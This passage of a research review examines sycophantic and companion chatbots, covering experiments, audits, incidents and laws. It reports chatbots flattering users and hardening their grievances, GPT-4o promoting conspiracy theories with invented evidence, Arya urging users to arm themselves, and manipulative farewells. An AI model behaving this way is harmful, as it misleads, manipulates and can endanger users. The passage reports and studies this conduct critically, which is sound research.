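|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's style | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's supposed author | 43% | 21% |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 25% | 10% |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and half of those with a sycophantic agent apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others. These figures come from the final version, published in *Science* in March 2026. The October 2025 preprint had only two experiments and lacked the one that varied the supposed author.

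The effects were smallest in the live conversations, which are closest to ordinary use. The experiments compared a flattering agent with a critical one and had no neutral agent, so some of the difference may come from the critical agent making people more apologetic than they would have been if left alone. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to design. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

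An agent can also make someone overconfident by its choice of examples. Suppose a player must find the rule behind sets of three numbers. The rule is "any increasing numbers", but the player guesses "even numbers that go up by two". If the agent offers 8, 10, 12, the example fits both rules and doesn't expose the mistake, whereas 3, 7, 20 would. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 people a task like this. Those who worked with an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds. Those who saw random examples that fitted the true rule discovered it about five times as often as the GPT group.

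### A test across thirty decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against the claim that agreement makes views more extreme. In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to somebody else and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. If agreement makes people more extreme, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart after talking to a chatbot.

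The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, but it still narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations compared with deciding without help. The extra-sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, but did not significantly widen it. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% predicted that AI advice would move people's views further apart.

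Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the useful information the chatbots also gave people. The gap narrowed more when a chatbot stated more facts and raised more arguments against the user's leaning. People may also discount flattery once they are used to it, which would explain why those who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than others.

This fits the earlier experiments better than it may seem to, because Rathje's team found no significant effect on extremity from GPT-4o without special instructions, and Cheng's experiments had no group without an agent. Making an agent more sycophantic seems to push people towards their own side. Whether they end up more extreme than if they had never used the agent depends on how much they learn from it.

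This result may not apply to hatred, though. An investor choosing between shares and bonds has a reason to want accurate information, while someone furious with migrants may want only support. Each conversation also covered a single decision, whereas a user may bring the same grievance to a companion chatbot for months. The experiments on agreement mostly measured opinions, decisions and willingness to apologise, so there is little direct evidence on whether agreement increases contempt for a group.

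Participants in the experiment also found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which suggests that users don't always want more flattery. In the experiments by Rathje and Cheng, people preferred the sycophantic agent, but the alternative was an agent that disagreed with them. People may well like some agreement but find more of it tiresome.

### What audits of replies can show

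Experiments on beliefs are slow and expensive, so many researchers test what chatbots write instead. In November 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues at the Queensland University of Technology posed as a "casually curious" person asking a chatbot whether a conspiracy theory they had heard about was true (*Just Asking Questions*, 2025). They asked seven chat systems neutral and leading questions about nine theories. One leading question was "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" Five of the theories were well known, such as the claim that aircraft spray harmful chemicals, and four concerned recent news.

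In an article for general readers, FitzGerald reports that every system tested presented false claims about the Kennedy assassination alongside legitimate information and was willing to speculate about who was involved. The systems were much firmer about theories involving race or antisemitism, such as the "Great Replacement", the claim of a plot to replace white populations. Grok-2 Mini's "Fun Mode" did worst, calling conspiracy theories "a more entertaining answer" and offering to make pictures of them. Perplexity, which linked its statements to sources, did best. These rankings are for 2024 systems and may not hold for their successors.

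An audit like this measures a chatbot's replies, not changes in belief, because no members of the public took part. Someone who reads a list of theories about Kennedy's death might become suspicious, get bored or already know them all. A safe-looking reply could also backfire, and FitzGerald and colleagues warn that bluntly refusing to discuss a theory may be nearly as damaging as endorsing it. To find out whether a chatbot changes beliefs, researchers have to ask people what they believe before and after talking to it, and compare them with people who talked about something else.

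The audit by Dukić and colleagues has the same limit, as Lena Slachmuijlder notes in *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*. Two analysts held conversations of up to ten exchanges with each system, playing users who ranged from curious to considering harmful action. They collected 180 replies per system. Arya, a chatbot from Gab.ai, gave 162 high-risk replies, and one of its replies included the line "Arm your household now." About one in 30 replies from the mainstream systems was high-risk. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently calmed the conversations down.

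Arya is an awkward example for the four-premise argument. It was by far the most dangerous system in the audit, but the researchers classed it as a general-purpose chatbot, not a companion. They attribute its results mainly to its design and its maker's aims. Arya also sometimes pushed extremist ideas unprompted, which is different from agreeing with the user.

The mainstream systems' average risk score rose from 1.6 to 2.1 out of 5 during the conversations. This may mean that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. But the analysts adapted their follow-up questions to each reply, so they may also have pressed harder where a system had started to concede. In one conversation about feminism, Nomi concluded "I will no longer defend feminism" after ten exchanges.

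### Conversations that lower belief and animosity

Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect lasted more than two months.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, repeated the test and also tested whether a chatbot could strengthen belief. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

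| Chatbot | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 |

The fall in belief of around a fifth matches the 2024 result, although these participants were undecided rather than committed believers. The similarly large rise in belief is worrying. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o backed the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second chatbot corrected the false claims. In the experiment with the unrestricted GPT-4o, these corrections left average belief almost six points below its starting level.

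Conversations in both directions also affected belief in theories that had not come up. The analysis was exploratory, but it gives some experimental support to FitzGerald's worry that believing one conspiracy theory, even one about Kennedy, makes people more open to others.

The chatbots were following instructions to persuade, so the results do not show how often they would promote a conspiracy theory unprompted. Newer models may also refuse such instructions. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for the theories, while standard GPT-4o had agreed 97% of the time.

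Conversations can also reduce dislike of political opponents. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue they cared about with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The researchers randomly varied which party the chatbot claimed to support and whether it agreed with the participant, then measured how much more warmly participants felt towards their own party than towards the other.

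This gap averaged 47.5 points before the conversations. Afterwards, compared with people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them, the gap was 5.3 points smaller among people whose chatbot belonged to the other party but agreed, and 3.1 points smaller among people whose chatbot belonged to their own party but disagreed. The 3.1-point difference arose mainly because people liked their own side a little less. Participants' opinions on the issues barely changed.

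Everyone in the experiment discussed politics with a chatbot, so part of the difference may have come from an agreeable ally making people more partisan. The differences in warmth had disappeared a month later. People also found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying, so they might not choose to have them. The 2026 study *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* uses a better comparison. Some participants spent five minutes learning about environmental policy from a chatbot playing a typical Republican, while others debated with a chatbot whether cats or dogs are better.

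### Human-likeness or the content of the argument

In these experiments, what the agent argued mattered much more than how human it seemed. One of Cheng's experiments compared warm, human-like replies with neutral, machine-like ones. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In another, some participants were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the reply higher if they thought a person had written it, but its advice swayed them just as much if they thought an AI had.

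Rathje's third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy, validation and one-sided facts. The sycophantic chatbot made attitudes more extreme than the disagreeable one did only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mostly made the conversation more enjoyable. Costello similarly found that instructing GPT-4o to use accurate claims removed about two thirds of its ability to promote conspiracy theories.

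A persona can still matter. In Kim's experiment, an agreeing chatbot's effects depended on the party it claimed to support, because people learned something about that party from it. Human-like details unrelated to politics, such as a name or a favourite food, would presumably not have changed anyone's view of Republicans.

Cheng's experiment on style also had people read just one reply about an imaginary quarrel, so it cannot rule out that a companion gains influence over months, as a friend does. Human-like design could also have an indirect effect if people return to a pleasant agent more often and so hear more one-sided facts. This argument seems more promising than the original, but testing it would require a long trial that varied warmth and one-sidedness separately.

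### From views to violence

The step from extreme views to hostile acts has the least evidence. Most people with extreme opinions never attack anyone, and Kim's experiment shows that dislike of opponents can change while opinions stay the same. The letters in Cheng's study are the closest the experiments come to measuring behaviour, and leaving out an apology is very different from hurting someone. Researchers cannot ethically run an experiment that tries to make people violent. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on how conversations about extremist topics relate to real-world action.

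According to Allen's *You Talkin' to Me?* (2025), Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, warned Parliament about the "terrorist chatbot", which extremists build to draw users into their beliefs. Dukić and colleagues, citing Hall's report, say that mainstream chatbots may pose a greater risk because many more people use them. Neither warning is evidence that such harm has occurred.

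In the best-known case, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told his Replika chatbot "girlfriend" about his plan. Dukić and colleagues call the case "paradigmatic" and say the chatbot's constant affirmation helped turn his fantasy into a belief that the killing would be moral, although it did not explicitly advocate terrorism.

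The evidence at his sentencing in 2023 supports only the more limited conclusion that the companion may have strengthened his resolve. Its messages encouraged him, but it cannot have given him the idea, because he had applied for military and police jobs in the hope of getting close to the royal family before he started using Replika that December. He was also seriously mentally ill. A criminal court has to decide what a defendant did and intended, and does not need to determine whether he would have acted without a chatbot.

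Dukić and colleagues also cite a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, and the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, as examples of people using AI to explore plans or choose targets. Chat records can show that an attacker asked for such help and whether the chatbot gave it. They are much weaker evidence that the chatbot changed the attacker's views, since someone researching an attack has usually formed those views already.

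Some of the other incidents that Dukić and colleagues describe as documented rest on allegations. For example, the claim that a chatbot led a user to consider causing mass casualties comes from a lawsuit against Google over its chatbot Gemini.

Like the lawsuits over young users' deaths, these cases cannot show how large the risk is. More than a billion people use AI, so some attackers will have used a chatbot, just as nearly all will have used a search engine. To test whether chatbots raise the risk, researchers would need to compare attackers with similar people who held the same grievances but did not attack. They would also need to know what chatbots wrote to both groups.

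## Design changes and laws that limit human-likeness

The main proposals for limiting human-likeness act on different steps in how agents cause harm, and a remedy has to act on the step that causes the harm in question. If one-sided facts harden people's views more than a friendly manner does, removing an agent's name will not stop it from reinforcing a user's grudge. Similarly, an agent that never flatters anyone could still claim to be lonely when the user is away.

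| Remedy | What it should change | What it would probably leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| No claims of feeling or experience | The belief that the agent has feelings to hurt | Flattery and bad advice |
| A less personal default style | The pull towards friendship or romance | Compulsive searching for answers |
| Reminders that the agent is a machine | Mistakes about who is replying | Attachment in users who already know |
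| Break prompts | The length of a sitting | How often the user comes back |
| Limits on memory and unprompted messages | The sense of a shared history, and being drawn back | The intensity of a single conversation |
| Referral to people | Reliance on the agent alone | A lack of people to turn to |
| Empathy without endorsement | Agreement that hardens a grievance | Attachment, which it might even deepen |

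### Making an agent less personal

Ibrahim's team made a chatbot seem less human to its users with just a system prompt. Kirk's month-long trial comes closest to testing whether such a change weakens attachment, and people with distant agents were slightly less sad at parting. But attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, so toning down a gushing companion only partly might make it more appealing.

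An impersonal style does not necessarily make an agent less useful. Models fine-tuned to be cold kept most of their accuracy. Myra Cheng, Sunny Yu and Dan Jurafsky reported in 2025 that people comparing replies preferred the less human-like one in many contexts. But the adolescents in Kim's study rated the more formal chatbot less helpful. A plain default seems right for an agent that mostly answers tax questions, but the choice is less clear for one that talks to lonely teenagers.

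*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) proposes a compromise for teenagers' AI companions. Their replies would stay warm, but they would have to be honest about not being human and could not imply that they have needs the user must satisfy. Users could delete a companion's memories, reset the relationship or leave without emotional pressure.

These proposals have not been tested as remedies, but there is some experimental support for letting users leave easily. In De Freitas's experiments, manipulative farewells kept people talking mostly out of curiosity or anger. Users would therefore lose very little if designers removed these farewells, though doing so might not reduce attachment.

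Limits on memory are harder to judge. Stored profiles made several models more sycophantic but barely affected Claude 4.6 Opus, so a developer might be able to reduce sycophancy without removing memory. Removing memory would also burden someone who would have to explain a bereavement again every evening. Letting users delete stored memories would be much less of a burden. Similarly, an agent could send unprompted messages only to users who ask for them, which would keep reminders to take tablets but remove messages such as "I've been thinking about you".

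### Empathy that leaves the judgement open

An agent can respond to a feeling without taking the user's side. To the user who feels lonely and calls the flatmates selfish, it might reply:

> "That sounds lonely, especially with people in the next room. I've only heard a little about your flatmates, so I can't tell whether they're being selfish. What happened? And is there anyone you'd like to see this week?"

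The reply is kind and uses "I", so it is not an attempt to minimise human-likeness, but it contains no claim to have feelings. Its last question directs the user towards other people without ending the conversation, unlike the stock refusals that GPT-4 gave to distressed users in 2023.

Cheng's experiments give indirect support for this approach, since agreement swayed people and a warm style made no clear difference. Withholding endorsement thus seems to matter more than withholding kindness. Participants also tended to see the agreeing replies as objective and fair, so a user may not notice when an agent has taken sides. For that reason, the agent in the sample reply says outright that it can't tell. But the experiments didn't include a sympathetic reply that left the question open. Researchers should test one and also measure attachment, since feeling understood may bring people back.

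### Reminders that the agent is a machine

Disclosing that a caller is a chatbot can have a large effect on people who would not otherwise have known. In 2019 Xueming Luo and colleagues reported an experiment in which a Chinese financial company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. A chatbot that did not disclose what it was sold as much as skilled employees. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

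Users of companion apps differ because they chose to download a chatbot. *Digital Companionship* (2025) reports that most of the Replika users it studied felt emotional connections at least as strong as human ones, while remaining aware that the chatbot was constructed. The people Cao's team interviewed also knew that their chatbots could not care about them, and confided in them anyway. Because such users already know what a reminder would tell them, it could reduce attachment only by drawing their attention to it.

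No published trial seems to have randomly assigned reminders to users of companion chatbots and measured their attachment. Kim's study of adolescents comes closest, but the participants only read conversations instead of talking to a chatbot themselves.

Reminders might help some people with delusions, but the usual wording is badly suited to them. A user who thinks a chatbot has become conscious already accepts that it is "not human". The reminder would have to state that the chatbot is not conscious, or at least explain why its claims to be conscious are poor evidence.

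Users can also mistake a chatbot that plays a therapist for a competent therapist. *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, 2025) compares this to an insect specialist who is assigned to teach music history and bluffs well enough for his students to think him an expert. Telling users "I am an AI" would not correct the mistake, because they may believe that the AI itself is competent. The paper recommends more openness about what an agent can do, along with "frictional design", the deliberate use of small obstacles to make people stop and think.

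Reminders could also cause distress. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that telling an isolated person that their one source of support isn't human may make them feel more alone. They weren't reporting a trial result, but their argument might fit some users. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes a Character.AI user who had created a chatbot of a girlfriend who had died. A pop-up reminder during that conversation would be cruel, and it would tell the user something they already know.

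Researchers could settle much of this with a trial that gives existing companion users a reminder at the start of each conversation, a reminder every hour or no reminder, then measures attachment and distress after a month. They would need to look separately at users who were already isolated, because a small average benefit could hide serious harm to them.

### Break prompts and referrals

The best evidence on break prompts comes from gambling. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths studied an online slot machine that showed a pop-up message after 1,000 consecutive games. With a plain message, players stopped in only 0.67% of the sessions that reached it. A new version, which told players how unusual such long play was and addressed common false beliefs about gambling, roughly doubled that share to 1.39%.

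Chatbot users may be more willing to stop than gamblers, since they are not trying to win back money. A timer would still fail to reach many of the people it is meant for. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for 90 minutes every night spends more than ten hours a week with it, but would never see a prompt that appears after two or three hours of continuous use.

Referral works only if the user has someone suitable to turn to. A crisis line is less useful to a widower who wants company than to a person in danger. Alerting parents may save a teenager's life, but a teenager whose parents are causing the distress may stop confiding in a chatbot known to send alerts.

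### What developers have changed since 2025

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025 and parental controls that September. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October, estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people.

OpenAI had retrained its model to respond differently when someone seemed attached to ChatGPT at the expense of other relationships or obligations. In one of its examples, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and the new model replies that it wants to add to the good things people give the user, not replace them. OpenAI reported the results in several ways:

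- On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, automated scoring found that 97% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standard, compared with 50% for the previous GPT-5.
- Clinicians who judged difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable replies than from GPT-4o.
- In real use, the rate of replies that fell short dropped by an estimated 80%.

Failures fell 94% by the automated scores, from 50% to 3%, which is a much larger drop than the clinicians found. The comparisons used different older models, so the figures do not contradict each other, but the 97% score is not an expert verdict. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies. OpenAI also wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and marked the results.

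A more basic limit is that all three figures describe replies, so they cannot show whether anyone became less dependent or saw more of their friends. Outside testing supports at least the direction of the change. *DelusionEval* found fewer expressions of a bond with the user in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-4o.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by the company's count 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has so many users that this was still a large group, and it probably included many of the people most attached to the model.

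Other companies have published policies with fewer measurements. In the constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, Anthropic asks the models to support people who rely on them emotionally while encouraging other sources of support. Character.AI went further in November 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It had first limited these conversations to two hours a day.

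### What the laws require

Lawmakers have relied heavily on reminders, the remedy with perhaps the weakest case for people who already know what they are talking to.

| Law | Agents covered | Main requirements | In force from | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Agents that simulate a lasting relationship | Tell all users that the agent is not human; respond to signs of suicide risk | 5 November 2025 | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
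| California's SB 243 | Agents that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Disclosure where users could be misled; suicide protocol; extra protection for known minors | 1 January 2026 | Lawsuits by people harmed |
| China's interim measures | Services offering continuing emotional interaction | No inducing of dependence; reminders; easy exit; no virtual partners or relatives for minors | 15 July 2026 | Regulators, with fines and suspension |
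| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Any AI system | No harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerability | 2 February 2025 | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI systems that interact directly with people | Disclosure, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), published by LegiScan, defines the chatbots it covers by what they can do, not by how their makers sell them, so it could cover a general-purpose chatbot. It excludes bots used only for customer service or technical help, and video-game characters that stick to the game. It excludes stand-alone voice assistants only if they neither sustain a relationship with the user nor produce output likely to stir the user's emotions. A smart speaker that asked how its owner was coping with a divorce could lose the exemption. The Future of Privacy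 Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that companies may struggle to tell which products count, for example when a customer keeps returning to the same chatbot.

The law gives adults little protection against attachment. An operator must tell them that the agent is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the agent is AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent the agent from producing sexually explicit images for minors. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, including referral to crisis services, before they can offer a companion agent to anyone. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever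 is greater. From July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's suicide prevention office.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a stricter law for children, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It limits the time minors can spend using chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Companies could be liable for failing to act. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT, and OpenAI supported it. It amends the section of SB 243 that contains the reminders, according to the text on GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 1119* (2026). Under California's usual rules, it cannot take effect before 1 January 2027 because it was not an urgency measure.

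New York's law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, is defined more narrowly. It covers only agents that remember earlier interactions to personalise later ones, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and sustain a dialogue on personal matters. A company might therefore avoid the law by redesigning its agent to stop asking unprompted questions. Operators must give the reminders to adults as well as children, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, though they need not give the opening reminder more than once a day.

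China's cyberspace regulator and four other government bodies issued the most detailed rules. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), gives all 32 articles. The rules cover services that imitate human personality and communication to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as care or companionship. They exclude customer service, work and study tools unless those tools also provide this kind of interaction.

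Article 8 bans pandering to users to the point that it causes emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. This comes close to a legal ban on sycophancy, although a regulator would have to determine whether the companion damaged the user's relationships or the user turned to it after they had already broken down. The same article bans verbal abuse and content that promotes ethnic hatred. Article 10 forbids companies from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact.

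The company must tell users that they are dealing with AI and remind them prominently if they show signs of dependence. It must also give them a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the agent must stop without prolonging the conversation. This rule would outlaw the farewells De Freitas studied. In a life-threatening crisis, the company must contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, even if the user is an adult.

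Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they need a parent's consent to offer other companions to children under 14. This is less strict than the ban on companion services for everyone under 18 that Forkast, a trade publication, describes. Fines reach 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (under $30,000) if someone's life or health has suffered. These fines are very small for a large technology company, so the power to suspend a service matters more.

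The European Union's AI Act has no special category for companion chatbots. Article 50 requires providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, as it probably is with a product advertised as an AI girlfriend. Article 5 could restrict companions more, because it bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation. A companion that made a lonely pensioner feel guilty for leaving might be banned if someone could prove significant harm, which is difficult with the evidence so far.

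In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company that owns the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million under privacy law, partly because Luka had no effective way of checking users' ages.

### The shutdowns in China

China's rules allow AI companions for adults and encourage using them to keep elderly people company, but several large companies withdrew theirs. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that the two largest platforms closed their customised personas ten days after announcing the closures. Forkast adds that ByteDance's Doubao sent users to a separate, more restricted app, while Alibaba's Qwen gave users no way to move their companions. The reported consequences of the rules have been withdrawals rather than fines.

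One user, Li, told reporters that it was like being "forced to be separated by our parents" (Fortune, 2026). *Crackdown on AI Lovers Ignites Heartbreak in China* (Siu, Osawa and Yang) describes a lonely 15-year-old in Shanghai who had relied on a Doubao companion for emotional support, and users considering how to get their companions restored. These are individual stories, and nobody has measured whether former users are now better or worse off on average. Users also grieved after Replika's 2023 update, so such reactions were easy to predict.

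In *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, the journalist Phoebe Zhang (2026) argues that policymakers should also support the people who were looking for comfort, since taking away an AI companion does not give them a friend.

### How far to restrict

In *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023), the consumer group Public Citizen argues for restricting human-like features for everyone. It says disclosure is not enough, because even a clearly labelled machine can lead people to imagine a mind behind its words. Companies already pay workers to reduce abusive output, and could likewise reduce first-person pronouns, human-sounding hesitations, opinions and personal anecdotes. Public Citizen says these features can be removed and "perhaps should be".

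The point about disclosure is well supported. The case for removing every human-like feature is weaker, because people who used a friendly agent for a month did not have measurably worse emotional or social health than people who used a distant one. A ban would also affect users who describe large benefits as well as those who have negative experiences. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* quotes a Character.AI user who wrote that a chatbot "got me through a really dark time". It also classified 4,432 posts, about a fifth of those it analysed, as showing emotional attachment, and found that the experience was often negative.

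Rules that protect only minors attract wider support, but their supporters disagree about how strict the rules should be. In 2025 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. An industry association had warned that the bill would "strongly disincentivize" companies from offering minors any chatbot, according to ArcaMax. Newsom did sign SB 243, which the head of the children's group Common Sense Media called "basically a Nothing Burger" (The Answer Detroit, *California governor signs law to protect kids*). The chief executive of Headspace, which has its own mental health chatbot, told Axios that the law struck a "reasonable balance" (*California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025).

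Children are less able than adults to foresee how a bond with a product may harm them, and they did not choose the family or school they may be using it to escape. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, reported in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI. The survey cannot establish that AI caused this preference. Age limits also burden adults, who may have to prove their age before discussing their private lives with a chatbot.

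Vulnerable adults are harder to protect selectively. A company can find out who is isolated or becoming dependent only by analysing intimate conversations, and it will miss some vulnerable people and wrongly flag others. Letting adults choose for themselves avoids that surveillance and respects people who know what they want. However, a choice made on the first evening is not very informed if attachment grows over months, and users cannot consent to a tactic that works because they don't notice it.

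A rule that covers adults is easiest to justify for features whose removal would deprive users of almost nothing, such as guilt-inducing farewells. There is much less reason to stop adults from using a companion with a name and an affectionate manner. Users who have one also need protection from its sudden disappearance. China's rules give them the right to copy their chat histories and require companies to announce a closure in advance where possible. The rules set no minimum notice period, so ten days' notice apparently met the requirement.
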